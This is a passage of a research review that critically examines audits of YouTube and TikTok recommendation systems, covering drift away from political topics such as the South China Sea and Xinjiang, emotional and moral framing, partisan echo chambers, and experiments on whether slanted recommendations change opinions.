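### No memory and no refusals

In the model, the next video depends only on the current one. Roth and colleagues collected each set of suggestions in a separate anonymous request, so the longer chains are calculated from single steps, not observed in real sessions. In a real session, three news videos in a row would probably make a fourth more likely.

Some evidence suggests that these probabilities change with a person's history. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, which played news videos in the background of people's browsers, participants became 1.51 times as likely to go from one news video to another.

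Averages over a whole category can also be misleading. Suppose that half of all news videos lead to more news 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and that viewers who stay on news stay within the same half. The average is still 60%, but the chance of five more news videos in a row is about 30%, compared with 8% if every news video led to more news 60% of the time. Videos about the South China Sea could belong to either half. Huang and Yang acknowledge that they studied only broad categories and that specific issues need separate work.

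The model also assumes that viewers accept every recommendation. If viewers in the two-category example turned down half of the entertainment recommended after news and picked another news video instead, news would lead to news 80% of the time, and the long-run share of news would rise from 20% to 33%. Real viewers turn down nearly all recommendations. Yu and colleagues recorded about 5.9 million recommended videos and 113,000 watched ones, or 52 recommendations for every video watched.

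### The rest of the sidebar

Roth and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same data. They looked at the suggestions that appeared most consistently beside each video, about 24 on average, and found that these tended to keep viewers within a category, especially in music and news.

Both findings could be right, because Huang and Yang counted only the top suggestion. A sidebar might be mostly news, with entertainment more common in the top position than in the others. In that case, someone who left autoplay on would move away from news sooner than someone who chose from the list. The two teams also grouped the smaller categories differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

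### Later measurements

YouTube has changed its recommender considerably since 2019, so these probabilities are best read as describing the earlier system. The closest later test of autoplay is the French audit from early 2022, *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, which covered more than 12,000 sessions. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of established news outlets fell by 28.6% (from about 210,000 to 150,000). Newspapers had the largest proportional drop, at two-thirds (from 24,000 to 8,000), while television channels fell by about 23% (from 96,000 to 74,000). Recommendations of creators native to YouTube, a group that included politicians' channels, rose by 27.5% (from 51,000 to 65,000).

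The researchers conclude that YouTube mainly changes which news producers it favours, rather than steering people away from news. They can't confirm this from their counts, because they labelled who made each video and not what it was about. The established outlets and native creators together received about 46,000 fewer recommendations at the fifth step than at the first. Smaller channels that the team hadn't labelled may have received those recommendations instead, and some of those channels could have been entertainment. The bots may also have collected fewer recommendations overall at later steps.

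Data from real users suggest that viewers' own choices matter too. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, which ran from November 2022 to January 2023, news made up a smaller share of what participants watched than of what YouTube recommended to them before the extra videos began. But those recommendations already reflected participants' past choices, and people can also reach videos through searches and subscriptions.

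In a 2021 study of viewing records, all six content categories that the researchers tracked became less common as sessions went on, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary, *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. The summary suggests that longer sessions moved towards subjects other than news. This fits Huang and Yang's prediction, but people may tire of news after a while, whatever YouTube recommends.

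### Shorts and longer videos on the South China Sea

Unlike these studies, Dagtas and colleagues looked at a territorial dispute. Their July 2025 paper on data retrieval compared recommendations for Shorts and longer videos, starting from seed videos about the South China Sea. For longer videos, their script recorded the first five sidebar suggestions, then the first five for each of those, and so on to depth 5. For Shorts, it scrolled through one feed to depth 50.

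| Measure | Longer videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Views, likes and comments | Rose gradually with depth | Jumped at the first recommendations |
| Joy | Rose gradually in the videos' own text and clearly in comments | Rose much faster, and by almost five times as much |
| Anger | Fell in titles, descriptions, transcripts and comments | Fell in titles and descriptions |
| Neutral tone | Rose in titles, descriptions and transcripts, and fell slightly in comments | Fell |
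| Toxicity | Average near zero, but the more toxic videos became more so | Average near zero, with a small rise |

Dagtas and colleagues conclude that the Shorts recommender is "much more dangerous and biased" than the one for ordinary videos. They reason that it starts recommending popular videos sooner and that its viewers have less control over what comes next.

Depth means something different in the two formats, however. By depth 5, a crawl that takes five suggestions from every video reaches 3,905 places in the recommendation tree, although the same video can appear in many of them. A Shorts feed reaches only five places by the same depth. The depth-5 average for longer videos therefore covers thousands of routes, including that of a viewer who always picks the fifth suggestion, while the average for Shorts covers only the route that YouTube chose.

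The fairest comparison between Shorts and longer videos is at depth 1, before the branches multiply. Popularity rose more sharply there on Shorts, so branching probably doesn't fully explain why it jumped on Shorts but rose gradually on longer videos. But the team collected the two sets differently in other ways. The script let Shorts play for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, whereas for longer videos it only waited for the page to load before recording the suggestions. It removed advertisements and live streams from the sidebar but left advertisements in the Shorts feed. The team also doesn't report how many seeds it used for each format or whether the two sets of seeds were equally popular.

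Part of the difference may come from the formats. In *Audience Engagement with Political Messaging on YouTube Shorts (Student Abstract)*, Narkar, Vohra and KhudaBukhsh studied 38,838 videos from 100 political channels and found that Shorts got more views and likes than longer videos but fewer comments. This alone wouldn't produce a jump, because the seeds in the Shorts chains were also Shorts. But if the format's advantage is larger for entertainment than for politics, the same move from politics to entertainment would raise view counts more on Shorts than on longer videos.

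Even the gradual rise on longer videos seems to conflict with the 2019 data, in which Roth and colleagues found that suggested videos usually had about as many views as the video they accompanied. But they split videos into only four groups by views, and the lowest group covered everything up to 143,000, so a step from a video with 500 views to one with 100,000 would count as no change. Keyword searches for a territorial dispute probably turn up many videos in that range.

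The toxicity results are the least informative. Dagtas and colleagues see them as a sign that YouTube is willing to recommend toxic videos to increase engagement, but the averages stay close to zero. Their software scores text, so the results could also reflect a change of vocabulary, such as joking insults in the title of a gaming video.

A more basic limitation is that this comparison didn't measure topic. On Shorts, the sudden rise in joy fits the move to entertainment that the relevance scores and thumbnails show. On longer videos, anger fell and neutral language increased, which could equally mean that YouTube led viewers from the dispute to cookery lessons or from angry commentary to sober news reports about it.

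*Long Story Short* (Jiang, Arya and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to compare the formats. News organisations often publish a long and a short version of the same story, and the study used these matched videos as seeds. This makes the choice of seeds a much less likely explanation for any difference in the recommendations. The team collected 50,000 pairs of long and short recommendations from political and non-political seeds, and compared how often the recommendations were political, how varied they were and how much engagement they received. It reports "fundamental differences" between the two recommenders. Researchers could apply the same design to paired reports on the South China Sea and score the first recommendation after each for relevance to the dispute.

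## Do tone and framing change along with the topic?

Tone changes when YouTube's recommendations move away from a political subject, but the studies of China-related videos don't establish that framing changes when the recommendations stay on the subject.

A chain of recommendations can stay on the same place while changing what viewers hear about it. Suppose someone watches a former detainee describe a camp in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. The next video is a Uyghur student's vlog, and the one after that is a tour of a market in Kashgar. A model scoring relevance to "Uyghurs" could rate all three highly, while the score for "human rights in Xinjiang" would fall at the second video. Neither score would show that the chain had moved from an accusation to a reassuring picture of the same place.

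Some publishers may intend that effect. ChinaFile's *In What Purport to be Lifestyle Videos, Uyghur Influencers Promote Beijing's Narrative* describes an analysis of about 500 Uyghur vlogs, which suggests they are government propaganda. This would be hard to tell from a title about a day at university. COSMOS's *Research Spotlight Narratives and Bias* summarises a 2024 paper arguing that titles and descriptions often don't reflect a video's content.

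### Separating tone from topic

A simple calculation shows how much of a change in tone can come from leaving the subject. Let s be the share of videos still on the subject, a the share of those that are angry, and b the share of all other videos that are angry. Then

Overall share of angry videos = sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose that all the seeds are on the subject and 60% of them are angry, while only 5% of videos on other subjects are.

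| Case | On the subject | Angry, on the subject | Angry, other subjects | Angry overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 100% | 60% | – | 60% |
| Most videos leave, same framing | 5% | 60% | 5% | 7.8% |
| Most videos leave, softer framing | 5% | 20% | 5% | 5.8% |
| All videos stay, softer framing | 100% | 20% | – | 20% |

In the second row, anger almost disappears overall, although the remaining videos on the subject are as angry as before. In the third row, those videos are much less angry, but the overall figure is only two percentage points lower. A graph of average emotion at each depth would look almost the same in both cases. The same problem affects the rise in joy on Shorts.

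### From a Chinese admiral to a youth channel

The best-documented case of a recommendation chain that stays on the subject of China involves Cheng Ho (also spelled Zheng He), a Muslim admiral who led Chinese fleets through Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean in the early 15th century. According to *Multilingual Analysis of YouTube's Recommendation System* (Onyepunuka, Alassad and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese Communist Party promotes a version of his story in which he peacefully spread Islam. The researchers see this as a way to win support for China's "Maritime Silk Road" and answer criticism of its treatment of the Uyghurs.

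The team searched YouTube for Indonesian phrases about the admiral and took the 50 most viewed results as seeds. It then collected five recommendations for each video, without any viewing history, and repeated this to depth 5. The crawl found 58,825 different videos, about 80% of which appeared at the last depth.

The researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the video titles into ten topics. They then compared the topic mix at different depths using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common:

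H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The recommendations moved further from the seed videos at each depth, but the steps became smaller after the first. Onyepunuka and colleagues conclude that YouTube "strives to keep the content between each adjacent depth similar", so that viewers leave the subject gradually.

A steady loss of the original subject would produce both patterns without any such effort. Suppose that at each depth, videos from a common pool replace half of the remaining Cheng Ho videos, so that the Cheng Ho share falls from 100% to 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The distance from the seeds then rises from 0.54 to 0.71 and 0.80, while the distance between neighbouring depths falls from 0.54 to 0.18 and 0.11.

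The claim about favourable themes rests on a different and much smaller part of the data. At each depth, the researchers looked at the three videos with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure of how well a video is connected to other well-connected videos. If xᵢ is the score of video i, then

λxᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ, summed over the videos j that recommend i

where λ is a scaling constant. The top videos at first concerned Cheng Ho. At depths 2 and 3, a series called "Cha Guan" began to appear among them, and by depth 4 it had replaced the admiral completely. The series comes from an Indonesian media company that makes videos on current events and pop culture for young people. Its episodes discussed China's economy and religious freedom there, which the researchers describe as a new "pro-China" topic.

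That is at most 15 videos out of 58,825. The paper doesn't describe how stance was judged, and a discussion of religious freedom in China could be favourable, critical or both. By depth 5, the top videos were in English and had much lower centrality scores, so the theme didn't last even among the most central videos. The researchers found no evidence that the recommendations helped spread disinformation.

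The emotion results don't help much either. Joy was the most common emotion in both Indonesian and English titles, but the model could assign only anger, fear, joy, love, surprise or sadness. With no neutral option, it would have to assign one of these even to a title like "The voyages of Cheng Ho, part 2". The researchers also translated the Indonesian titles into English first, which could have changed their tone. The master's thesis *Multicultural Analysis of Topic and Emotion Drift on YouTube's Recommendation System* (Onyepunuka, 2023) reports the same seeds and crawl, so it doesn't independently confirm these results.

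### The recommender, the publishers or the audience?

Even if the "Cha Guan" episodes were favourable to China, their high centrality wouldn't mean that YouTube prefers such videos. Episodes of one series often appear beside each other in the sidebar, and a video's eigenvector centrality rises when other central videos link to it. Episodes of a long series on any subject can therefore score highly by linking to one another, even if few viewers reach them from elsewhere.

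Audience habits are another plausible explanation. An Indonesian who watches a video about a Chinese Muslim admiral may well be curious about how Muslims live in China today. If many viewers watched videos on both subjects, a recommender trained on viewing sequences would connect the two without any information about which government the videos favour.

Publishers affect the result by deciding what is available. Alpermann and Malzer (2023) studied the YouTube channels of two Chinese state media outlets and found that the outlets responded to international pressure over Xinjiang by producing more videos about the region. If favourable videos become a larger part of the supply, a recommender that ignores stance will probably suggest more of them. This doesn't directly explain "Cha Guan", since its producer is an Indonesian company.

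Audiences and publishers can also shape framing together. For Domino Theory's *YouTube's Algorithm Tangles Up Political and Apolitical Content About China*, journalists spent a couple of days watching channels that praise life in China and following some of the recommendations. YouTube mixed political videos with apolitical travel vlogs, and the journalists suspected that creators were copying phrases that had worked for others. The test was informal and had no comparison account, but it shows how a viewer could move between politics and tourism in either direction because the videos have similar titles and shared audiences.

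To detect a preference for one stance, researchers would need pairs of favourable and critical videos about China that match in language, age, format, channel size and views. They could then check which video in each pair YouTube recommends more often from the same seeds. The Cheng Ho study had no critical videos to compare, and its researchers left competing narratives for future work.

### Moral language in videos about the Uyghurs

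The COSMOS team also followed recommendations from videos about the conflict between the Chinese government and the Uyghurs, and measured emotion, moral language and network structure. According to Cakmak and colleagues, the team's earlier work, including this case, shows that YouTube promotes joyful or neutral videos over angry or fearful ones. Cakmak and Agarwal go further and say the recommendations suppress "moral critique".

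The moral measurements come from moral foundations theory, which treats moral judgement as resting on a few basic concerns. Tshimula, Chikhaoui and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Moral Foundations from Web Trending Topics*, list five, each with a positive and a negative side: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A common way to measure them is to count words from a dictionary, in which "cruel" might belong to harm and "traitor" to betrayal. In its simplest form, the score for a foundation is

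Score = words associated with the foundation / all words in the text

The mix of moral foundations is more informative about framing than the total amount of moral language. If the focus of videos about Xinjiang shifted from mostly harm to mostly loyalty to the nation, the framing would clearly have changed, even if the total stayed the same.

Word counts don't show who is accusing whom, though. "The police were cruel and betrayed these families" and "the separatists were cruel and betrayed their country" take opposite sides, but they would get almost the same scores because each contains one word for harm and one for betrayal. Scores are also hard to compare across languages. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) was created because English resources alone were inadequate for analysing moral language in Chinese. It contains 25,761 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, labelled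 using ten categories that separate the positive and negative sides of each moral foundation. A recommendation chain about Xinjiang may include videos in Chinese, English and Uyghur, so a change in moral score could partly reflect a change of language.

A fall in moral language is also not enough to show that recommendations are "suppressing" moral critique. If the recommendation chain moves from the Uyghurs to other subjects, moral language will decline, as anger did in the earlier table. Evidence of suppression would have to come from videos that are still about the Uyghurs.

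### Flags and faces in Taiwan's election

Pictures can frame a topic in ways that titles and word counts don't capture. A thumbnail with a party flag presents a candidate differently from one with a chart of house prices. COSMOS's *Research Spotlight Role of Symbolic Communication on Algorithmic Bias* describes a 2024 study that sorted videos about Taiwan's presidential election by whether their thumbnails contained social, cultural or political symbols. Videos with symbols formed more cohesive communities, meaning that recommendations linked them more closely to one another.

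A later journal article extended the comparison across several recommendation depths. According to COSMOS's *Hot Off the Press Influence of Symbolic Content on Algorithmic Bias*, videos with symbols scored significantly higher on three measures:

- eigenvector centrality
- closeness centrality, which is higher when a video is fewer steps from the others
- PageRank, which estimates how often someone clicking recommendations at random would land on a video

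Degree (the number of direct links a video has) and betweenness (how often it lies on the shortest route between two others) differed less. COSMOS concludes that the recommender amplifies symbolic content and reinforces echo chambers.

Videos with flags and party logos in their thumbnails may cluster because they share a subject and an audience, rather than because of the symbols. They are probably more often about the election, and more often from news channels, than videos without symbols. A fairer test would compare election videos from the same channel with and without symbols. YouTube also lets some creators test several thumbnails for one video, which would hold everything else constant.

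As with the "Cha Guan" episodes, recommendations between tightly clustered videos can raise their eigenvector scores even when the videos are hard to reach from the rest of YouTube. Recommendations collected through simulated browsing also can't show that any actual viewer is in an echo chamber.

### Several changes or one?

Cakmak's dissertation (May 2026) brings together the work on the Uyghurs, the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. Cakmak argues that recommendations move away from the seed in several ways at once, and calls this "multimodal algorithmic drift". On longer videos, the changes involve relevance, emotional tone, moral framing, concentration of engagement and network structure. On Shorts, they include relevance, topic, engagement and the images in thumbnails and keyframes.

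The description is believable, and it fits the Cheng Ho crawl, where the distance from the seeds kept growing. But these measures aren't independent. If a chain goes from a protest in Xinjiang to a baking lesson, that single change of topic lowers relevance and anger, removes words about harm, and replaces images of police with images of cake. The agreement among the four measures makes it more certain that the chain left the subject, but adds little evidence that YouTube selects on emotion, morality or imagery.

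Researchers could check this with data they already have by comparing seed videos and recommendations that score equally high for relevance. If the recommendations still showed less anger and moral criticism, the change of topic couldn't fully explain the drop.

### Accounts that choose the angriest video

In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) reached an apparently opposite result. They found that YouTube's recommendations contained more anger for accounts that kept choosing angry videos.

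Researchers ran 560 sock puppet accounts on ordinary YouTube, starting from videos about news, fitness or gaming, or from videos picked at random. At each of 100 steps, an account chose from 20 "Up Next" videos the one whose transcript best matched its assigned preference. Software scored the transcripts by counting words linked to anger, grievance or group identity, or by rating positive or negative sentiment. One set of accounts had a deliberately meaningless preference for transcripts with a high proportion of the letter "h". A control set chose videos at random.

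The table shows how much the average score of the recommended videos exceeded the control accounts' average. "n.s." marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

| Preference | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 138% | 271% | 116% | 90% |
| Grievance | 60% (n.s.) | 163% | 148% | 61% (n.s.) |
| Group identity | 84% | 74% | 65% | 55% |
| Negativity | 77% | 46% | 55% | 24% (n.s.) |
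| Positivity | 49% | 41% | 4% (n.s.) | 46% |
| Letter "h" | 32% (n.s.) | 27% (n.s.) | 25% (n.s.) | 20% |

The percentages exaggerate some of the differences, because angry words are rare, so a few more can double the score. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores, is easier to compare. For accounts starting from news, d was 0.73 for anger, 1.03 for negativity and 0.50 for positivity. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.73 would mean a video recommended to an anger-seeking account had about a 70% chance of being angrier than one recommended to a control account.

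The paper's title reflects only part of the findings, since accounts that sought positive videos also got more of them from three of the four starting points. From randomly picked videos, the increase in positivity was larger than the increase in negativity. The order of the list changed very little. Among news accounts, the correlation between a video's anger score and its rank was only 0.05, although Habib and Nithyanand describe the overall pattern as a strong correlation.

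Scores for the letter "h", a useful check, rose by 20–32%, although only the increase from randomly picked videos was significant. Choosing an extreme video and receiving similar ones can therefore raise a score somewhat, even if YouTube's recommendations don't favor what is being scored.

### Why the results don't conflict

The COSMOS audits compare recommendations with their seeds, whereas Habib and Nithyanand compare accounts that express a preference with accounts that don't, so both findings can be true of the same feed. Suppose the seed has an anger score of 10, and the control account's recommendations average 2 after several steps. If the anger-seeking account's average were 138% higher, it would be about 4.8, which is more than twice the control's average but less than half the seed's score.

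How the accounts chose videos also matters. The COSMOS crawlers showed no preference among the videos, whereas an anger-seeking account always picks the angriest of 20, so YouTube's next recommendations to it always follow an angry video.

Habib and Nithyanand tested whether this came from the account's history or from the video it was watching. For each video an account chose, they also requested recommendations without signing in. They expected the signed-in recommendations to match the account's preference more closely, but mostly found the reverse. In news, the signed-in recommendations contained about 8% less anger than the anonymous ones. Exceptions included grievance and negativity in news, which were 12% and 4% higher in the signed-in recommendations.

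So even without any viewing history, YouTube recommends angry videos after an angry one to some extent. This makes it less likely that YouTube simply avoids angry videos, as the COSMOS results might suggest. History may still have some influence. Habib and Nithyanand also collected recommendations for the same set of videos from every account, and report that the emotional preferences carried over to these recommendations. Because the videos were identical, this result is better evidence of personalisation than the main comparison.

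Several differences between the studies remain. The sock puppets skipped videos without an English transcript, which would have excluded many music and wordless clips that could make a chain more cheerful. They also used transcripts of longer videos, while the Cheng Ho study scored only titles and the Shorts audits examined a different format. A direct test would start anger-seeking, joy-seeking and random accounts from the same video about a territorial dispute and record tone and relevance at every step.

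### Holding the subject constant

Habib and Nithyanand don't isolate framing either. An account that seeks out angry videos could start with a report on a budget and end up with crime stories, which would raise its score even if people discussed the budget in the same way as before. The Cheng Ho and Taiwan studies also don't compare different framings of one subject while holding other features of the videos constant.

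Measuring changes in tone and framing requires labels for stance, which can be hard to assign even by hand. When the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online influence, had people label search results as favourable to China or otherwise, coders disagreed on 22.7% of YouTube videos for "Xinjiang", compared with 4.1% for "Uyghur". The "Xinjiang" search probably brings up more travel and folk-dance videos, and it is harder to tell whether these have a political purpose.

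A study would also need enough videos that stay on the subject. At the one-in-20 rate in the earlier example, the main Shorts audit would have only about 106 relevant South China Sea videos to label at depth 1. An estimate that half of them favoured China would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Cutting the margin to five points would require about 384 relevant videos, which would take nearly 7,700 seeds at the same rate.

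## Do recommendations confine viewers to one political side and change their views?

Recommendations can favour the political side a viewer already watches, but on YouTube the viewer's own choices seem to explain most one-sided viewing. Experiments that changed people's video recommendations have found little short-term effect on their political opinions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about a dispute between China and the Philippines.

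### Choosing a video or following a rule

For *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues had 1,639 American users log in to their own accounts in autumn 2020 and start from one of 24 videos. Some users then clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one.

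YouTube recommended somewhat more conservative videos to Republicans than to everyone else when people chose for themselves what to watch. The difference disappeared when they followed a rule for choosing videos, even though their accounts still held their viewing histories. The researchers conclude that YouTube's echo chambers are mild and come mainly from user behaviour.

An earlier analysis from the same project, which Brookings published in 2022, found a small but statistically significant difference between liberals and conservatives, even among people following a rule. The later analysis compared Republicans with everyone else, which may explain part of the change. In both analyses, the effect of viewing history on the slant of these recommendations was small.

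The recommender still contributes to the result when people choose what to watch. In both groups, the ideology of the current video strongly predicted that of the next recommendations, and the two most recent videos mattered most. A Republican who clicks on a conservative video therefore gets more conservative videos to choose from. If YouTube had ignored the current video, the same preferences would probably have produced a smaller gap.

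Brown and colleagues call this matching a "content rabbit hole", which is confusing because it doesn't involve a move towards extremes, and on average they found no such move. The 2022 analysis did identify 14 of 527 users, about 3%, whose recommendations became both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. But that threshold is relative, so some recommendations would count as extreme even if YouTube had recommended nothing more radical than cable news.

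### Letting YouTube take over from a real viewer

Hosseinmardi and colleagues got similar results from counterfactual bots they ran in early 2023. Bots that switched from replaying a real person's viewing history to following recommendations generally ended up watching less partisan videos than the bot that kept to the history.

The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's viewing history. After accounting for earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.047 for random homepage recommendations, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for random sidebar suggestions. These differences are modest, since the partisan scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. The gaps didn't change as the bots watched more videos.

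Of the 125 histories in the experiment, 93 were mostly far-right, although such histories made up only about 1% of the original pool. The researchers chose this mix because a random sample would have contained too few far-right viewers. An additional experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

The team also found that after people watched several far-right videos in quick succession, their viewing was more partisan than that of the bots following recommendations. The gap generally grew with the length of the burst. This suggests that these bursts reflect a change in what people want to watch, and that YouTube doesn't respond by recommending increasingly partisan videos.

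In another test, the bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were as moderate as a centrist viewer's. The homepage also became more moderate, but it still offered a few far-right videos after 90. Watching 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

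These results are consistent with YouTube's statement that the sidebar relies mainly on the current video, while the homepage relies mainly on watch history. A study of the sidebar alone could therefore underestimate how long an old preference continues to affect recommendations.

The team also found that following recommendations had no consistent effect on how popular the videos were, whereas in the Shorts audits views jumped at the first recommendation. The formats differ, but the team's bots also started from videos that real people had watched, which makes it more plausible that some of the jump on Shorts came from obscure seed videos.

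### Earlier audits with opposite slants

Two older YouTube audits found stronger personalisation, but their results differed on which side YouTube favoured. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppet accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions ranging from very left to very right. The top homepage recommendation matched the account's position 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the figures were 33.6% and 48.0%.

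The accounts also received some recommendations from the other side. About 16% of top recommendations to very-left accounts leaned right or very right, and about 8% of those to very-right accounts leaned left or very left.

The accounts then followed "Up next" suggestions for 20 steps. Very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos by the end of the trail, but very-left accounts got no such increase in very-left videos. Among videos that matched an account's side, the average slant, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), barely changed, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right.

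Recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classified as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one. That figure sounds alarming next to 2.5%, but a low rate adds up over a long trail. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2% chance of leading to such a channel, the chance of at least one would be

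1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, found a slant in the other direction. Between December 2022 and January 2023, they had 360 new accounts watch 30 videos from one of six political classes, then 30 from the same class or another. They counted an account as having escaped its original class once recommendations from the new class outnumbered those from the old one and stayed ahead. Escaping from far right to far left took two videos on average, while the reverse took 29. Like the counterfactual bots, these accounts were generally steered away from both extremes by the recommendations.

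Part of the left slant may come from comedy, because the dataset classed late-night talk shows as left. Many recommendations to left-leaning accounts were therefore entertainment or comedy videos. Left-leaning videos also had the most views of any class. The researchers adjusted for the number of videos in each class, but apparently not for views, so YouTube may have been recommending popular shows regardless of their politics.

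| Audit | Viewers | How researchers judged slant | Reported lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Real users' accounts | Text describing each video | Moderately conservative |
| Haroon and colleagues | Trained sock puppets | Which partisans' followers tweeted the video | Right |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | New accounts, then trained ones | Labels from earlier studies of political channels | Left |

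A claim about overall slant depends on where researchers place the political centre. These audits used three different ways to place it and collected their data at different times, so together they are weak evidence that YouTube favours either side. However, all of them found little or no movement towards extremes.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

The more recent evidence of a partisan skew comes from TikTok. The team that had found a left slant on YouTube set up 21 new TikTok accounts each week from late April to early November 2024, all appearing to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most watched up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then spent six days watching whatever the main feed played. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 met the team's requirements, producing more than 280,000 recommendations.

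Ibrahim and colleagues found that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Both figures are probably percentage-point differences. The team's write-up, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own side 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts, a gap of 8.4 points.

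By this measure, Republican accounts were closer to being in a filter bubble than Democratic ones. The team had found the opposite slant on YouTube, so its own politics are less likely to explain its results.

The researchers tested whether popularity could explain the observed Republican skew by building 48 models that sampled videos according to likes, comments, followers and similar measures. None came close to reproducing it. In an earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the models predicted a Democratic lean.

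But the models could use only publicly available data, which doesn't include watch time. The choice of training videos may also have affected the results. The Republican channels were more often run by independent creators, and the Democratic ones by officeholders. If TikTok users who watch independent creators also watch other political commentary, the two sets of accounts may have been likely to receive different recommendations from the start, even though the researchers matched the channels on followers and likes. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and don't claim that TikTok intended the skew.

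Language models could label only videos with English transcripts, which made up about 23% of the distinct videos recommended. A sample of videos without transcripts had a similar partisan mix, so this limitation probably didn't create the skew.

The slant also varied by subject. According to the 2025 version, 58.9% of the partisan foreign-policy videos shown to Democratic accounts leaned Republican, as did 56.9% of those about Gaza. Republican accounts saw the highest share of opposing videos on abortion, at 25.0%. Republican-aligned videos covered foreign policy more often overall, so the supply of videos may explain much of this. Still, a feed can mostly match a person's politics and lean the other way on an international conflict.

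### One-sided feeds with hardly any politics

These audits mostly measure which political side the recommendations favour, whereas the Shorts audits measure whether they stay on the subject. A feed can be heavily one-sided in its politics while containing very little of it. Let P be the share of videos that are political and c the share of those from the viewer's own side. Then

Share from the opposing side = P(1 − c)

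If 3% of a feed is political and 90% of that comes from the viewer's side, 2.7% of the feed presents the viewer's side and 0.3% presents the other. In a feed that is 60% political and evenly balanced, each side would make up 30%. The first feed is more one-sided, but its viewer would spend far less time on partisan videos.

In the 2023 YouTube audit, news and politics made up 3% of homepage recommendations to new accounts. This fits the explanation that anonymous Shorts sessions move to a default feed with little politics. Such a feed would be hard to detect in the audit's later results on political slant, because the researchers analysed only sets of recommendations in which at least half the videos had a political label.

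Some of the apparent moderation on YouTube could be topical divergence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used partisan scores that average zero across about 7.5 million channels. Most cookery or music channels would probably score close to zero, so a move from a far-right commentator to a cookery lesson would count as a move to the centre. Brown's team estimated an ideology for every video, including non-political ones. If its model tended to place music and sport slightly to the right, a general move towards entertainment would look like a conservative pull on everyone. Both teams could check this by repeating their analyses with only political videos.

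Personalisation helps explain why some accounts keep getting political videos. On TikTok, the share of political videos rose sharply after the partisan training, then declined as the accounts watched everything the feed played. It stayed well above that of untrained accounts throughout the six days. The other TikTok audits also found that some topics persisted when accounts showed interest in them. An anonymous Shorts session starts with one political clip instead of 400, so it has much less political viewing history to keep politics in the feed.

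The format also matters, because a person can keep choosing political videos from a sidebar but not from a swiped feed. Even in the sidebar, a conservative video about the South China Sea dispute could lead to conservative videos about taxes and immigration. A partisanship score would then stay almost constant while relevance to the dispute fell to zero.

American left–right scores are also a poor measure of stance on the dispute. Republicans and Democrats can both oppose China's claims, and a Filipino viewer may support the Philippine government's position without fitting either American label.

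### More partisan recommendations, similar opinions

A feed can be one-sided without changing anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues tested whether one-sided recommendations change people's views, using an imitation of YouTube that they built and real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Their first three experiments compared a balanced recommender with a slanted one and included 6,044 people after exclusions.

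In those three experiments, participants answered questions about their views and returned about a week later to watch up to five videos. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Some participants, also chosen at random, got the slanted recommender, which drew three of its four suggestions from the same side as the last video.

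This was a fairly weak bubble, because one choice from the opposing side reversed the slant of the next list. If someone picks at random and qₙ is the chance that choice n comes from the side of the starting video, then

qₙ₊₁ = 0.75qₙ + 0.25(1 − qₙ) = 0.25 + 0.5qₙ

The chance starts at 100% and falls to 75%, 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1% over the four choices. The average of those four figures is about 62%, only 12 percentage points more than under the balanced recommender.

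The actual differences were about 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, or roughly a quarter of a video and half a video over four choices. The experiments therefore tested the effect of a different recommender quite well, but they didn't give most people a much more partisan set of videos.

The team combined answers about each policy into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most differences between the recommenders were too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step to the right on every five-point question.

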